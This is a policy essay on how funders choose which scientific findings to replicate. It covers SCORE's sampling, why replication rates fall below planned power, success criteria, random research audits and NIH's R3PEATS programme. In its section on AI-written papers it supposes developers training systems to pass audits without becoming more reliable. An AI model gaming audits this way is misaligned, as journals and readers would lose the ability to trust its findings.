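A random sample of papers is not a random sample of findings, because most papers report many results. The psychology project usually took a result from the last experiment in a paper. This rule is easy to follow and stops teams from picking the result they most doubt. But the last experiment might refine the main finding, and its result might be more or less likely to replicate than the first experiment's.

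The economics project used a longer procedure, which Gordon and colleagues describe. Its organisers chose the result given most emphasis in each paper. If several were equally central, they preferred one about economic efficiency. If there was still a tie, they preferred one from the last experiment, and if that didn't settle it, they drew lots.

Which result to test from each paper depends on what the funder wants to know. It should test the central result if it wants to know how often papers' main claims hold up, or draw at random from all the significant results if it wants to know how far to trust any significant result in a journal. Either way, it should write the rule down before anyone looks at the papers, and have two people apply it independently to see whether they pick the same result.

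### Where SCORE stopped being random

SCORE made the most serious attempt so far to represent the social and behavioural sciences. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, its organisers aimed for a random selection of about 30,000 papers, balanced by journal and year, and drew 3,900 of them at random. Of these, 1,500 were eligible, and teams completed replications of 164.

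The selection stopped being random when the organisers matched papers with teams, because the matches depended on money, expertise and interest. Psychology made up 24% of the original pool but 35% of the papers that teams replicated, while political science's share fell from 14% to 9%.

We can correct for the change in the mix of disciplines by weighting each discipline's replication rate by its share of the 3,900 papers. This gives about 50%, almost the same as the published 49%, because the disciplines had similar rates and those with rates furthest from the average had small shares.

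Differences within disciplines could matter more. Teams were more likely to take on a psychology study that needs an hour of students' time than one that follows families for ten years. According to the paper, it is easy to think of reasons why research that needs more resources would replicate more often, less often or equally often. The published 95% confidence interval, from 44% to 55%, covers only chance variation. Teams completed replications for 11% of the eligible papers. If the other 89% had a true rate of 70%, the rate for the whole pool would be 68%.

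Two comparisons suggest that the bias was not very large. Teams completed replications for 139 of 600 eligible papers (23%) in the first phase and 25 of 900 (3%) in the second, but the replication rates were similar, at 49.5% and 48.0%. Replications that collected new data also succeeded about as often (48%) as those that used existing data (51%), although the two kinds of study differ greatly in cost. But neither comparison includes the studies that nobody could repeat.

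The rate also depends on how we count papers with several claims. SCORE tested 274 claims, and 55% of them replicated. Giving each paper equal weight, however many of its claims the teams tested, lowers the rate to 49%. Equal weighting makes sense if a paper's claims succeed or fail together, but if they do so independently, it makes sense to count each claim separately.

Finally, SCORE tested only positive results from fairly prominent journals, so its rate doesn't apply to null results, qualitative research or obscure journals.

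### Why replication rates fall below their planned power

Replicators often choose a sample size that would give 90% power to detect the original estimate. Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?*, showed that fewer than 90% of real effects will usually replicate under this rule, even if nobody manipulated their data and journals published every study.

In his example, many teams test a drug whose true effect is 2.5 times the standard error of their studies. Their estimates vary by chance, and those above 1.96 standard errors are significant. The significant estimates average 2.99 standard errors. If replicators give each replication 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original estimate, only 77% of the replications succeed.

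One reason is that significant estimates tend to be too high, so replications planned from them have too few participants to detect the smaller true effect. Another is that an overestimate lowers power more than an equally large underestimate raises it. Suppose the true effect is 2.5 and the replication is planned for 90% power. If the original estimate is 3.0, the replication has only 77% power, and if the estimate is 2.0, it has 98%, for an average of about 88%. UNSW's *Why are replication rates so low?*, which summarises later work by Vu, identifies this asymmetry as the main mechanism. Finally, a few original estimates will have the wrong sign by chance, and a replication has at most a 2.5% chance of repeating such a mistake.

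Vu also compared three publication policies. Journals published everything, published only significant results, or were five times as likely to publish insignificant ones. The replication rate was 77% under all three. The reason is that the rate counts only originals that were significant, so it makes no difference how many insignificant results journals publish. A campaign to publish more null results could therefore succeed without changing the replication rate. (It might change the rate indirectly if researchers became less tempted to manipulate their results, as Vu acknowledges.)

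To see how much this explains in practice, Vu predicted the replication rates of two projects from the original studies alone.

| | Planned power | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 92% | 60% | 61% |
| Psychology | 92% | 54% | 36% |

The model explains the whole gap in economics and about two-thirds of it in psychology. The rest of the gap in psychology may come from manipulated analyses, poor measurement or differences between the original studies and the replications.

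*Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) found that selecting significant results could by itself produce all of the psychology project's headline figures, including the 83% of effects that shrank. This is compatible with Vu's result, which estimated what was likely rather than what was possible. Both imply that a low replication rate alone is not evidence of bad research practices.

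SCORE tried to avoid the problem by using large samples. Its replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. A study with 545 participants, SCORE's median, is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.25 but has only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10.

This makes it hard to convert a replication rate into the share of findings that are true. Under the formula used earlier to convert forecasts, a rate of 49% implies that about half of the findings are true if replications have 95% power to detect real effects, and about three-quarters if they have 65% power. Choosing targets at random avoids bias in selecting them but does not resolve this uncertainty.

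### What rate to expect

A funder needs a benchmark for its replication rate, and planned power is a poor one. Rubin argues in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* that we can't call a rate low without a benchmark, and that nobody knows what the best rate is. A field that tests risky ideas should expect many failures, while a field whose findings guide medical treatment should have few. Researchers' forecasts are also a poor benchmark because they tend to be too optimistic.

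The original p-values provide a better benchmark. Suppose half of a random sample of psychology findings have a p-value of .05 and half have one of .005. The estimates in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* imply that we should expect about 33% to succeed in replications with the original sample size. A rate of 15% in a large sample would then suggest an additional problem.

Few findings have p-values low enough to make a successful replication likely. For an 80% chance of success in a replication of the same size as the original study, a psychology finding needs a p-value below about .00005, and only 10% of the findings in the sample met that threshold. In experimental economics the threshold is .00006, and 17% of findings met it.

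Replications with larger samples succeed more often. The paper estimates that the sample sizes chosen by the psychology, economics and *Science* and *Nature* projects raised their expected replication rates by 30% to 36%, compared with using the original sample sizes. So a funder could appear to improve a field's replication rate just by paying for larger samples. To compare two fields or two periods fairly, the funder should calculate an expected rate for each from the p-values and sample sizes, and publish it beside the observed rate.

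### What counts as a success

The criterion for success can change the replication rate even more than the choice of targets. SCORE applied 13 criteria to its replications, and four of them illustrate how much the rate can vary.

| A replication succeeds if... | Rate |
|---|---|
| the original estimate lies within its 95% confidence interval | 29% |
| it finds a significant effect in the original direction | 49% |
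| it does not rule out an effect that the original study had 33% power to detect | 69% |
| the original and new data together show a significant effect in the original direction | 75% |

The first criterion is strict because large replications have narrow confidence intervals and because an effect much bigger than the original counts as a failure. The last is lenient because every original result was positive, which biases the combined data toward a positive result. Using significance alone also hides an important difference between failures. In SCORE, 40% of papers had no significant effect when repeated, and another 10% had a significant effect in the opposite direction.

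Criteria vary between projects too. Many Labs 2 required a p-value below .0001, because its samples were so large that even a trivial effect could have reached .05.

*A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* examined 31 replication projects and found that rates varied widely between projects and within them, depending on the criterion. It found no overall improvement over time and no robust link between replication rates and field or journal impact. It also found signs that projects had selectively reported extreme rates based on confidence intervals. A funder should therefore choose its main criterion before seeing any results. Significance in the original direction is a reasonable choice because it applies to almost any study and most earlier projects used it, but the funder should also report the effect sizes.

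Perhaps no criterion is good enough to judge whether an individual finding has replicated. López-Nicolás (2026) simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that, at typical sample sizes, the criteria could not reliably determine whether a replication had succeeded. One original study and one replication often provide too little information for a definite conclusion.

He also reanalysed SCORE's data with methods that combine each original study with its replication and correct for likely exaggeration in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's. Between 59% and 81% of the pairs showed evidence of some effect, depending on the method. Many findings that failed by the usual criterion may therefore reflect real effects that are much smaller than originally reported.

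A funder estimating a replication rate can tolerate some doubtful verdicts, because it doesn't need to declare any particular finding true or false. Correcting an influential claim requires a firm verdict on that claim, so a funder with that goal should expect to pay for more than one replication.

### Reserving part of the budget for a random draw

Drawing every target at random would waste much of a small budget on findings that few people use. A practical compromise is to choose most targets by their value and reserve the rest for a random draw. For a random sample of *n* findings with replication rate *p*, the margin of error is:

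**margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

With a rate of 50%, the margins are:

| Random targets | Margin of error | Cost at $75,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | $1.5 million |
| 40 | ±15 points | $3 million |
| 100 | ±10 points | $7.5 million |
| 400 | ±5 points | $30 million |

Forty randomly chosen targets is a sensible minimum for many programmes. Replicating them would use only 6% of the $50 million a year that Buck proposed for replication in the United States. A sample of this size can distinguish a field where 30% of findings replicate from one where 70% do, but it can't show whether a reform has worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, a funder would need about 385 random targets before the reform and another 385 after it.

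The results from hand-picked targets can still contribute to the estimate. Suppose a funder has 1,000 candidates, replicates the 60 with the highest scores, and draws 40 at random from the other 940. Twenty of the 60 replicate, and 22 of the 40. Each of the 60 was certain to be chosen, so it has a weight of 1. Each of the 40 represents 940 / 40 findings, so it has a weight of 23.5. The weighted rate is (20 + 22 × 23.5) / 1,000, or about 54%, compared with an unweighted rate of 42%. The margin of error is still about 14 percentage points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the random draw.

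Some of the 40 will be impossible to repeat, and replacing them with easier studies would bring back the bias that random selection was meant to prevent. If teams complete 30 and 15 succeed, the observed rate is 50%. But the rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 38%, if the missing ten would all have failed, to 63%, if they would all have succeeded. That range is almost as wide as the margin of error from sampling 40 findings.

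A funder can reduce these losses by removing clearly infeasible studies before the draw and reporting how many it removed. It should also set aside extra money for the random targets, since some will cost far more than average. If it can't afford to complete an expensive sample, it would do better to draw from a narrower group of findings, such as online experiments in one field, and complete nearly all of them.

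## Auditing at random to deter unreliable claims

Random selection can also make every researcher more careful, even if the chance of a check is small. Random government audits have reduced corruption in this way. The case for random audits is weaker in science, where many errors are honest and a failed replication is poor evidence that the author was careless.

### How many papers to audit

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule if they expect to do better that way than by using their time for something else. Suppose that a researcher can cut corners, for example by trying ten analyses and reporting only the best. The gain is a quicker or more striking paper. The risk is that an auditor will pick the paper, find the problem and impose a penalty. Cutting corners stops paying, on average, when:

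**chance of an audit × chance of detection × penalty > gain from cutting corners**

If the gain is 1, the penalty is 20 and auditors detect half of the problems they look for, auditing 10% of papers gives an expected penalty of 0.10 × 0.50 × 20 = 1. This equals the gain, so a funder would need to audit slightly more than 10% to deter unreliable claims.

A larger penalty can make up for fewer audits. Becker pointed out that this saves money, because catching people is expensive. But a funder that audited 1% of papers would need a penalty of 200, and there is a limit to how much a researcher can lose. With a penalty of 2, even auditing every paper would only cancel the gain. Penalties may now be about that small, since authors lose few or no citations when a replication fails.

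Severe penalties may also deter less than the formula implies. In data Becker cites on seven serious crimes, offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If researchers respond the same way, frequent audits with moderate penalties would work better than rare audits with harsh ones.

### Why authors must not be able to predict audits

If a journal always audits its spring issue, authors can be careful in spring and careless for the rest of the year. Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game, in which an inspector with few inspections tries to catch someone who would like to break a rule. Any predictable schedule fails because the other side works around it. But if the other side always obeyed the rule, the inspector would be tempted to save money by not inspecting, so that isn't stable either. In equilibrium, the inspector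 chooses at random when to inspect, and the other side chooses at random when to break the rule.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, worked out the best schedule when the other side can count the inspections already used. Suppose that a journal can audit one of its next four issues, that an audit always catches a violation, and that catching one is worth as much to the journal as missing one costs it. The journal should audit the first issue with a probability of 1/5. If it still has its audit, it should use it on the second issue with a probability of 1/4 and on the third with a probability of 1/3, and otherwise on the fourth. Overall, the first three issues each have a 20% chance of an audit and the last has 40%. The last has the highest chance because an early audit leaves authors free to cut corners for the rest of the year.

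A journal can avoid this problem by giving each paper the same independent chance of an audit, so that past audits reveal nothing about future ones. It should also announce the odds and stick to them. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to a random schedule can get full compliance for as long as any inspections remain. Without that commitment, the inspected party sometimes breaks the rule. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this advantage "leadership" in *Inspection games*. Drawing lots in public is a simple way to make the commitment believable.

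### Simulations of competing laboratories

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated 100 laboratories that competed to publish. Each had an effort score from 1 to 100, and laboratories that made less effort ran more studies but had more false positives. One hypothesis in ten was true, and every laboratory started with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The laboratories that published most were the most likely to produce "child" laboratories, which inherited their habits. Without audits, low effort spread in 99.8% of the simulations, until the false-positive rate reached 67%.

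The team then added random audits of laboratories with at least 50 papers. Auditors would examine a laboratory's papers and records without repeating its experiments, but the team assumed that they would learn its true false-positive rate. Laboratories in the worst third closed. Each audited laboratory, its parent and its children raised their effort by five points. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the decline in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%.

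Barnett and colleagues estimated that auditing 1.94% of the 94,000 NIH-funded papers each year would cost $15.9 million. That is about $8,700 per audited paper, or a month of an auditor's salary. But they also say that one auditor would cover ten papers in a month, which would reduce the total to about $1.6 million. Auditing 10% of the papers would cost between $8 million and $82 million, depending on whether an auditor covers ten papers a month or one. Replicating 10% of them at Dworkin's price of $75,000 each would cost $705 million.

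How well the audits worked depended heavily on how laboratories responded. The table shows the results when the team changed one assumption at a time, starting from the version that audited 1.35% of papers.

| Change to the model | Simulations in which audits prevented the decline |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| No laboratory closes | 90% |
| Nobody raises their effort | 0.4% |
| Only the audited laboratory raises its effort | 5% |
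| Only its parent and children raise their effort | 43% |
| Effort rises by 1 point instead of 5 | 100% |
| Effort rises by 10 points instead of 5 | 9% |
| Laboratories start with an effort of 50 instead of 75 | 0% |

Closing bad laboratories did not help. Most of the benefit came from laboratories that nobody had audited. Audits that improved laboratories too much were counterproductive, because the reformed laboratories published too little to compete. Audits also failed if laboratories started out only slightly more careless, with a false-positive rate of about 7%. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real laboratories may already be worse than this and need far more audits.

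The simulation assumes a response to audits instead of deriving it from the risk of a penalty, so it does not show that auditing 2% of papers would deter anyone. Under the deterrence condition, if audits detect 50% of unreliable claims, an audit rate of 1.94% would require a penalty about 100 times the gain.

Even severe penalties might not be enough. In an earlier model, *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) gave authors a penalty worth 100 papers each time one of their findings failed to replicate. Effort still fell to the minimum, though more slowly, when half of all studies were replications. Penalties could make careless laboratories do worse than careful ones on average, but a few careless ones escaped the penalties, published more than anyone else, and had the most influence on the next generation. The deterrence condition compares averages, so it can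 fail in a field where only the most productive researchers get jobs.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this model from its written description and found a coding error in the original. Correcting the error changed how often laboratories chose to run replications, but not the conclusion about effort.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, obtained a more hopeful result by assuming that effort improves the choice of hypotheses as well as the testing. In their main example, the hypotheses a laboratory tests have a 1% chance of being true if it makes no effort and a nearly 25% chance if it makes great effort. Careful laboratories then get more true positives to publish, which can make up for working more slowly. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort did not help,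 because effort no longer brought any advantage.

In this model, a field can settle into either careful or careless work, depending on where it starts. Replication alone could not sustain careful work. But when laboratories could also choose better hypotheses, devoting 10% of studies to replication was sometimes enough to lead the field to careful work. Replications imposed by an outside agency also widened the range of starting points from which a field improved. So audits are more promising in fields whose theories help researchers pick good hypotheses than in fields where researchers mostly guess.

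### Evidence from government audits

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from public spending. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. He told a random selection that government auditors would definitely check their project, while the rest faced the usual 4% chance. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate what each had cost. On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing share by eight percentage points.

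If the response were proportional, raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 10% would have reduced missing spending by only half a percentage point. Even in villages certain of an audit, almost 20% of the money was missing. Olken suggests this may be because auditors mostly found procedural faults, which could not prove a crime. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps to replace the money they could no longer take.

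Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has held public lotteries to decide which municipalities to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. They attribute most of this difference to fear of legal consequences. An audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, which suggests that a funder should publicise its audits.

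Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that is closer to what a research funder might do. The government warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Other Brazilian evidence is less favourable. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that the only short-run improvement was in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

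There is less evidence about random audits in science. Barnett and colleagues mention that Science Foundation Ireland has introduced random audits of laboratory scientists' data and experimental details. They also say that random checks work well against tax evasion and drunk driving. Reproducibility is high at the political science journals that check authors' files, but those authors know the check is coming, and a small chance of an audit may affect them differently.

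### Honest errors and risky research

Stealing road money is deliberate, but a researcher can publish a false finding without doing anything wrong. Avis and colleagues found that audits reduced corruption but not mismanagement, which is closer to honest error. A penalty can encourage researchers to double-check their code or recruit more participants, but some findings will still be false by chance.

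This makes a failed replication a poor basis for punishment. The table shows how often significant findings would fail a replication with 80% power. Careful authors have a 5% false-positive rate and careless ones 20%, and all the original studies have 80% power.

| | Careful author | Careless author |
|---|---|---|
| Bold hypotheses (10% true) | 47% | 72% |
| Safe hypotheses (50% true) | 24% | 35% |

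A careful author who tests bold ideas would have more failed replications than a careless one who tests safe ideas, so punishing failures would push researchers towards safe topics. Reason reported in 2026 that members of an NIH advisory council had raised a similar worry about plans for replication centres.

The audits would also have to be more frequent, because careful authors sometimes fail them too, and only the difference between careful and careless authors' failure rates discourages carelessness. For bold hypotheses, that difference is 25 percentage points, so if the penalty for failing is 20 and the gain from cutting corners is 1, the funder would need to audit 20% of papers. Careful authors would then face an expected penalty of 1.9 per paper, nearly twice the gain from cutting corners. For safe hypotheses, the funder would need to audit 47% of papers.

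A funder should instead treat a failed replication as a reason to investigate, and penalise only what the researchers could control, such as inventing data or hiding changes to a preregistered plan. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* argues that laboratories' claims to use safeguards such as randomisation and blinding are useful only if others can verify them. Auditors can check such claims from records, often for much less than a replication costs.

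Researchers might respond by moving to topics that are hard to check, much as the Indonesian officials switched to hiring relatives. If auditors detect only 10% of the problems in a topic instead of 50%, deterrence requires auditing half the papers instead of a tenth. A funder should therefore audit more often where problems are harder to detect, and treat an unexplained refusal to share records as a failed audit.

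### When an AI system writes the paper

A penalty works only if it falls on someone who cares about it and can change how the work is done. When an AI system writes a paper, that means the people who run, train or sell the system.

A company that produces papers decides how many to submit and how much to spend on checking them. Suppose it saves $100 per paper by skipping a check. If a journal audits 10% of papers and detects half of the problems in them, the penalty for each detected problem must exceed $2,000 to make skipping the check unprofitable. Banning the company may not deter it if it can return under another name. The journal could instead require a deposit for each paper and keep it if an audit finds a fault.

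A researcher who puts their name to AI-written papers also risks their career, but can lose it only once. If each careless paper has a 5% chance of being caught, someone who submits 50 has a 92% chance of at least one penalty, so submitting another 50 adds little risk. Penalties for researchers who submit many papers should therefore grow with the number of faults found.

Developers will care about audits if they lose customers when their systems fail them. Journals could make such losses more likely by recording which system wrote each paper and publishing each system's audit results. But developers might then train their systems to pass the audits without making the systems' findings more reliable, so auditors should vary what they check and sometimes collect new data.

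Mass production also makes carelessness easier to prove. With bold hypotheses and the failure rates in the table, about 24 of 50 replications would fail for a careful producer, compared with about 36 for a careless one. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so a funder could penalise a producer for its whole record without proving fault in any single paper.

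## Running a replication funding programme

Besides ranking candidates, a funder must decide who may propose targets, who makes the final choice and whether the original authors can refuse. The Dutch Research Council let researchers propose replications of influential studies and paid for 24 projects. The NIH asked authors to volunteer their own work, then ran a prize for ideas. It later planned a set of replication centres, but these were missing from the final budget after NIH advisers objected. The experience of both funders suggests that a programme will check fewer doubtful findings if it gives the original authors more control.

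### An open call for influential studies

The Dutch council published its rules in 2016 and ran three calls for proposals between 2017 and 2019, with a budget of €3 million. *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme from the funded researchers' point of view. Every project had to repeat "cornerstone research", which the council defined as work with "substantial consequences with respect to theory or policy". Projects could last up to two years. They could reanalyse the original data or collect new data with the original protocol, but not test the same question with a different protocol.

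The 24 projects were 22 replications and two reproductions, and cost no more than €125,000 on average. Eighteen of the replications were in social science, three in medicine and one in the humanities. Humanities researchers could apply only in the last round. In an open call, the mix of fields depends partly on who applies.

The cornerstone rule is easy to understand, but it covers only one of the things that make a replication valuable. A famous finding that ten replications already support would meet it, although an eleventh would teach us little. Under the rule, funders also judge a study by the consequences it has had, not by who will rely on it next. A funder could fix both problems by asking applicants why the finding is in doubt and who is about to use it.

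The grantees complained most about the protocol, because they often found they had to depart from the original methods to improve parts of the study. Such changes make sense when the original has a flaw, like the power pose study's gambling task. But if a replication changes several things and fails, defenders of the original can blame the changes. If the budget allows, a team can run the original and improved protocols side by side. Otherwise, the funder should allow changes that the team justifies before collecting data.

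In Issues in Science and Technology in November 2026, three council staff members looked back on the programme. They wrote that low replication rates are generally attributed to bias, incomplete reporting and the uncertainty of research rather than widespread fraud. They also pointed out that a failed replication can be the replicator's fault. A funder that agrees should review a replication team's plans as critically as a new study's.

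Open calls also take up a lot of researchers' time. With a success rate of about 10%, funding 24 projects means rejecting roughly 216 proposals. If each took two weeks to write, the rejected ones would have taken more than eight years of work. A short first-round application, naming only the target and the reason for choosing it, would avoid most of this.

### Asking authors to volunteer their own work

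The NIH created its first dedicated replication scheme in response to an instruction from Congress. According to report language reprinted by the Good Science Project, Congress provided $10 million for replicating "significant lines of research" and for looking for signs of fraud. The House had suggested $50 million. Under the scheme, NIH-funded researchers could propose their own studies and receive up to $50,000 to have someone else repeat them.

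Kaiser (2025), in *NIH sets out to double check biomedical studies*, reported in *Science* that hardly any investigators seemed interested in having their work repeated. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), a set of slides for the agency's advisers, lists eight replications among the results of earlier efforts, all completed by one contract laboratory. Even if all eight came from this scheme and each received the maximum, the total would be only about $400,000.

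The low uptake is unsurprising, because an author whose paper is already published gains little from a successful replication and could lose a lot from a failed one. The authors who volunteer are probably the most confident, and their findings, being less doubtful than most, are poor targets.

Replicating only the findings that researchers volunteer also rules out two of the three aims of replication. Those findings aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how reliable a field is, and a check that researchers can decline won't deter poor work.

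A funder still needs the original authors' help. They can lend materials, point out mistakes in the plan and supply missing details. The cancer biology team needed such details for every experiment. But the authors' help doesn't guarantee that a result will replicate. Amgen's scientists failed to repeat some results even when they worked alongside the original researchers.

Funders should probably seek the original authors' advice on a replication without requiring their permission. The funder could give them a month to comment on the protocol, publish their comments with the result, and pay them for their time. A funder that also paid for the original study can make sharing materials a condition of that study's grant.

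### Paying people for nominations

In September 2025 the NIH launched a Replication Prize, and in May 2026 it announced the winners. One track offered up to $50,000 each to researchers who had made replication part of their normal work. The other offered up to $5,000 each for ideas about what to replicate. This is a cheap way to collect nominations: the NIH (2026) lists 20 winners in the ideas track, so those prizes cost at most $100,000.

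Some of the winning ideas are specific enough for a team to test. One is a trial at several sites of whether time-restricted eating improves metabolism. Another is to test whether removing amyloid plaques from the brain is a reliable sign that an Alzheimer's drug will help patients think better, a question that affects how regulators approve such drugs. Others are closer to research programmes than replication targets, such as making human brain organoids (small clusters of brain tissue grown in a lab) more consistent.

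A funder could get more usable nominations by asking for the claim, the paper it comes from, and a decision that depends on it. It should also say in advance how many of the nominated claims it will pay to replicate. The NIH prizes paid only for ideas, and the NIH needed a separate programme to carry any of them out.

### How the NIH lost its replication centres

That programme was meant to be R3PEATS. The NIH presented it in January 2026 to the Council of Councils, a group of outside advisers who review agency-wide plans. The largest part was a set of replication centres, each specialising in certain methods, that would repeat high-impact studies. NIH institutes or outside researchers would suggest targets, and a steering committee of outside experts would rank them.

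The advisers raised many objections, according to the meeting's minutes (NIH, 2026). Jennifer Manly thought the plan paid too much attention to repeating studies and too little to making original studies rigorous. Karen Johnston said that researchers already knew how to do rigorous work, but that cost and lack of academic credit stopped them from replicating studies. She also worried that only select groups would be invited to have their work replicated, a concern nearly opposite to not wanting to be checked. The council agreed that the plan wasn't ready for a vote.

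In May, the NIH presented a second version of the plan, with a smaller budget for the centres and new awards for individual researchers. FABBS's *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026), a report from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, describes remaining concerns that the plan might concentrate replication in a few institutions and might make the NIH the arbiter of which findings are strong or weak. According to Neely's *NIH Council of Councils Discusses Emerging Priorities* (2026), the council voted to defer the plan again. A third version went on the agenda for 10 September, and the NIH announced the programme later that month.

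| Version | Total over five years | Replication centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $175 million | $100 million | 57% |
| May 2026 | $161.7 million | $74.4 million | 46% |
| September 2026 | $174 million | None listed | 0% |

At Dworkin's price of $75,000 each, the centres' budget would have paid for at most 1,333 replications under the January plan and 992 under the May plan. The actual numbers would have been lower, because the centres also had to develop standard procedures and investigate why results differ between laboratories.

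Concentrating the choice of targets is a concern because whoever picks them has real power over other people's reputations. Under the May plan, set out in NIH's *R3PEATS*, the organisations receiving R3PEATS money would nominate the steering committee that reviews their projects. The NIH would have to approve the members, but the organisations would still have a conflict of interest. A funder could avoid this by appointing the committee itself or drawing its members by lot from a list of qualified people.

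Some advisers also feared political misuse. Manly asked for assurance that nobody would use replication to discredit particular fields, and Johnston asked about an executive order requiring a political appointee to review proposals. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, answered that normal peer review would be hard to bias against a field. A stronger safeguard would be to publish the selection rules and every candidate finding's score, and to choose some findings at random.

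The objection that the NIH would become an arbiter is easier to answer, because a funder can pay for a replication without judging the finding. The May plan already required the centres to define success and failure before each experiment and to report results in the context of other evidence.

### Whether R3PEATS will replicate anything

In October, Reason published an article by Aaron Brown with a headline saying that the programme "will not check anything". He reported that the September budget had five parts:

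- $45 million for "multi-team triangulation"
- $44.75 million for "network and community"
- $42.4 million for "grassroots rigor projects"
- $38.25 million for "rigor scholar cohort awards"
- $3.75 million for NIH staff and workshops

He wrote that none of it was set aside for replicating published findings. He blamed the advisers, most of whom he described as researchers with NIH grants.

The NIH's earlier documents support much of this account. The centres were the largest item in both previous budgets, but they are not among the five items listed in September. In October the agency described R3PEATS as supporting research, partnerships, infrastructure and training, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026), which doesn't mention repeating studies either.

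But a programme can still check findings without earmarking money for replication. Triangulation usually means testing one hypothesis with several different methods. The January slides listed it separately from direct replication, so Brown is right not to count it as direct replication. It can still expose a false finding, and it can catch a flaw that an exact repeat would copy. When two methods disagree, though, researchers can argue for years about which one to believe. The grassroots projects might also include some replications, because the May plan had small awards for researchers who would repeat an important study and then extend it, but the budget headings don't guarantee this.

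Brown's explanation is also too simple. Some advisers worried that replications would "re-adjudicate established science", as he reports from the May minutes, but the January minutes show that others wanted clearer incentives, evidence from earlier schemes, and more opportunities for ordinary laboratories to take part.

Bhattacharya also favoured many small projects over a few centres. He told the council that standards, methods and costs differ between fields, so scientists in each field should decide what to replicate. He wanted reviewers to identify the findings that were holding a field back, and researchers to propose replications. On its strategy page, the agency similarly promises to involve researchers in selecting areas ripe for replication.

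This approach uses specialists' knowledge, but it works badly in fields where researchers don't want their work checked. Derksen and colleagues note that some social psychologists reject direct replication altogether, because they think behaviour depends too much on context for a failed replication to mean anything. If those psychologists chose the targets, they might not choose any. A funder should therefore also let people outside a field, such as doctors or officials who use its findings, nominate targets.

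Researchers can also apply for replication money elsewhere in the NIH. *Enhancing Scientific Rigor, Transparency and Replicability*, an NIH notice to applicants, says that the agency's centre for complementary health is particularly interested in studies that strengthen replication in areas such as probiotics and brain imaging of pain. This interest doesn't mean that money has been set aside, and such proposals may still have to compete with new research.

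### Planning the replication before the finding exists

A funder can avoid some of these arguments by deciding to replicate a finding before anyone knows what it is. The NIH did this in its recent autism research programme, which paid for two validation centres alongside 11 original projects. Nobody can complain of being singled out, because every team knows from the start that others will check its work. The replications can also begin as soon as the first results arrive.

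Germany's research ministry links replication to the decision about whether to test a treatment on people. In 2018 it published a call for confirmatory preclinical studies, in which several laboratories repeat a promising animal experiment under stricter conditions. Reviewers can then ask whether a failed replication would stop a clinical trial. The NIH has a similar network for stroke, which has tested 11 compounds.

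These designs suit fields with a clear next step. They can't correct influential findings already in the literature, so a funder who wants to do that still needs a way to choose which existing findings to replicate.

### Comparing ways to choose and pay

Programmes so far have mostly used open calls and commissioned lists, in which the funder or its committee chooses the targets and then finds teams. Funders have at least three other options. In regranting, the funder gives a budget to a few trusted people or organisations and lets them decide how to spend it. In a vote, researchers choose among candidate findings. With a bounty, the funder names a finding and a price, and pays any qualified team that completes the replication.

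| Mechanism | Speed | Targeting | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Slow, because of proposals and review | Depends on what applicants want to study | Open to all, but favours people with time to write proposals |
| Commissioned list | Slow to set up, then fast | Best, if the committee weighs influence, doubt and cost | Depends on who sits on the committee |
| Regranting | Fast | As good as the regranter's judgement | Favours people the regranter knows |
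| Vote | Fast | Favours famous findings | Broad, but large fields outvote small ones |
| Bounty | Fast for cheap studies | Good, if the funder writes the list | Excludes teams that can't pay their costs in advance |

**Speed.** A commissioned list is slow mainly because the funder has to agree on the rules and hire teams. Under the May plan, the replication centres would have spent their first year planning and started replicating in October 2027 at the earliest, 20 months after the NIH first presented the idea. Delays like this make a replication less valuable, as in Dworkin's model. The best argument for having centres is that, once they exist, they can take on a new target without another round of hiring.

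DARPA's support for SCORE came close to regranting. According to Reason, the agency gave the Center for Open Science $7.6 million, and the centre organised the replication teams. An organisation that already has contacts in hundreds of laboratories can start much sooner than a government agency. To limit favouritism, a funder can split the money among several regranters, ban them from paying their own laboratories, and publish their reasons for each choice.

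A vote on which findings to replicate is inexpensive, but it reflects what interests people more than what they doubt, so it is more useful for collecting nominations than for making the final choice. The decision market on 41 online experiments improved on a simple vote because traders made money only if their forecasts were right.

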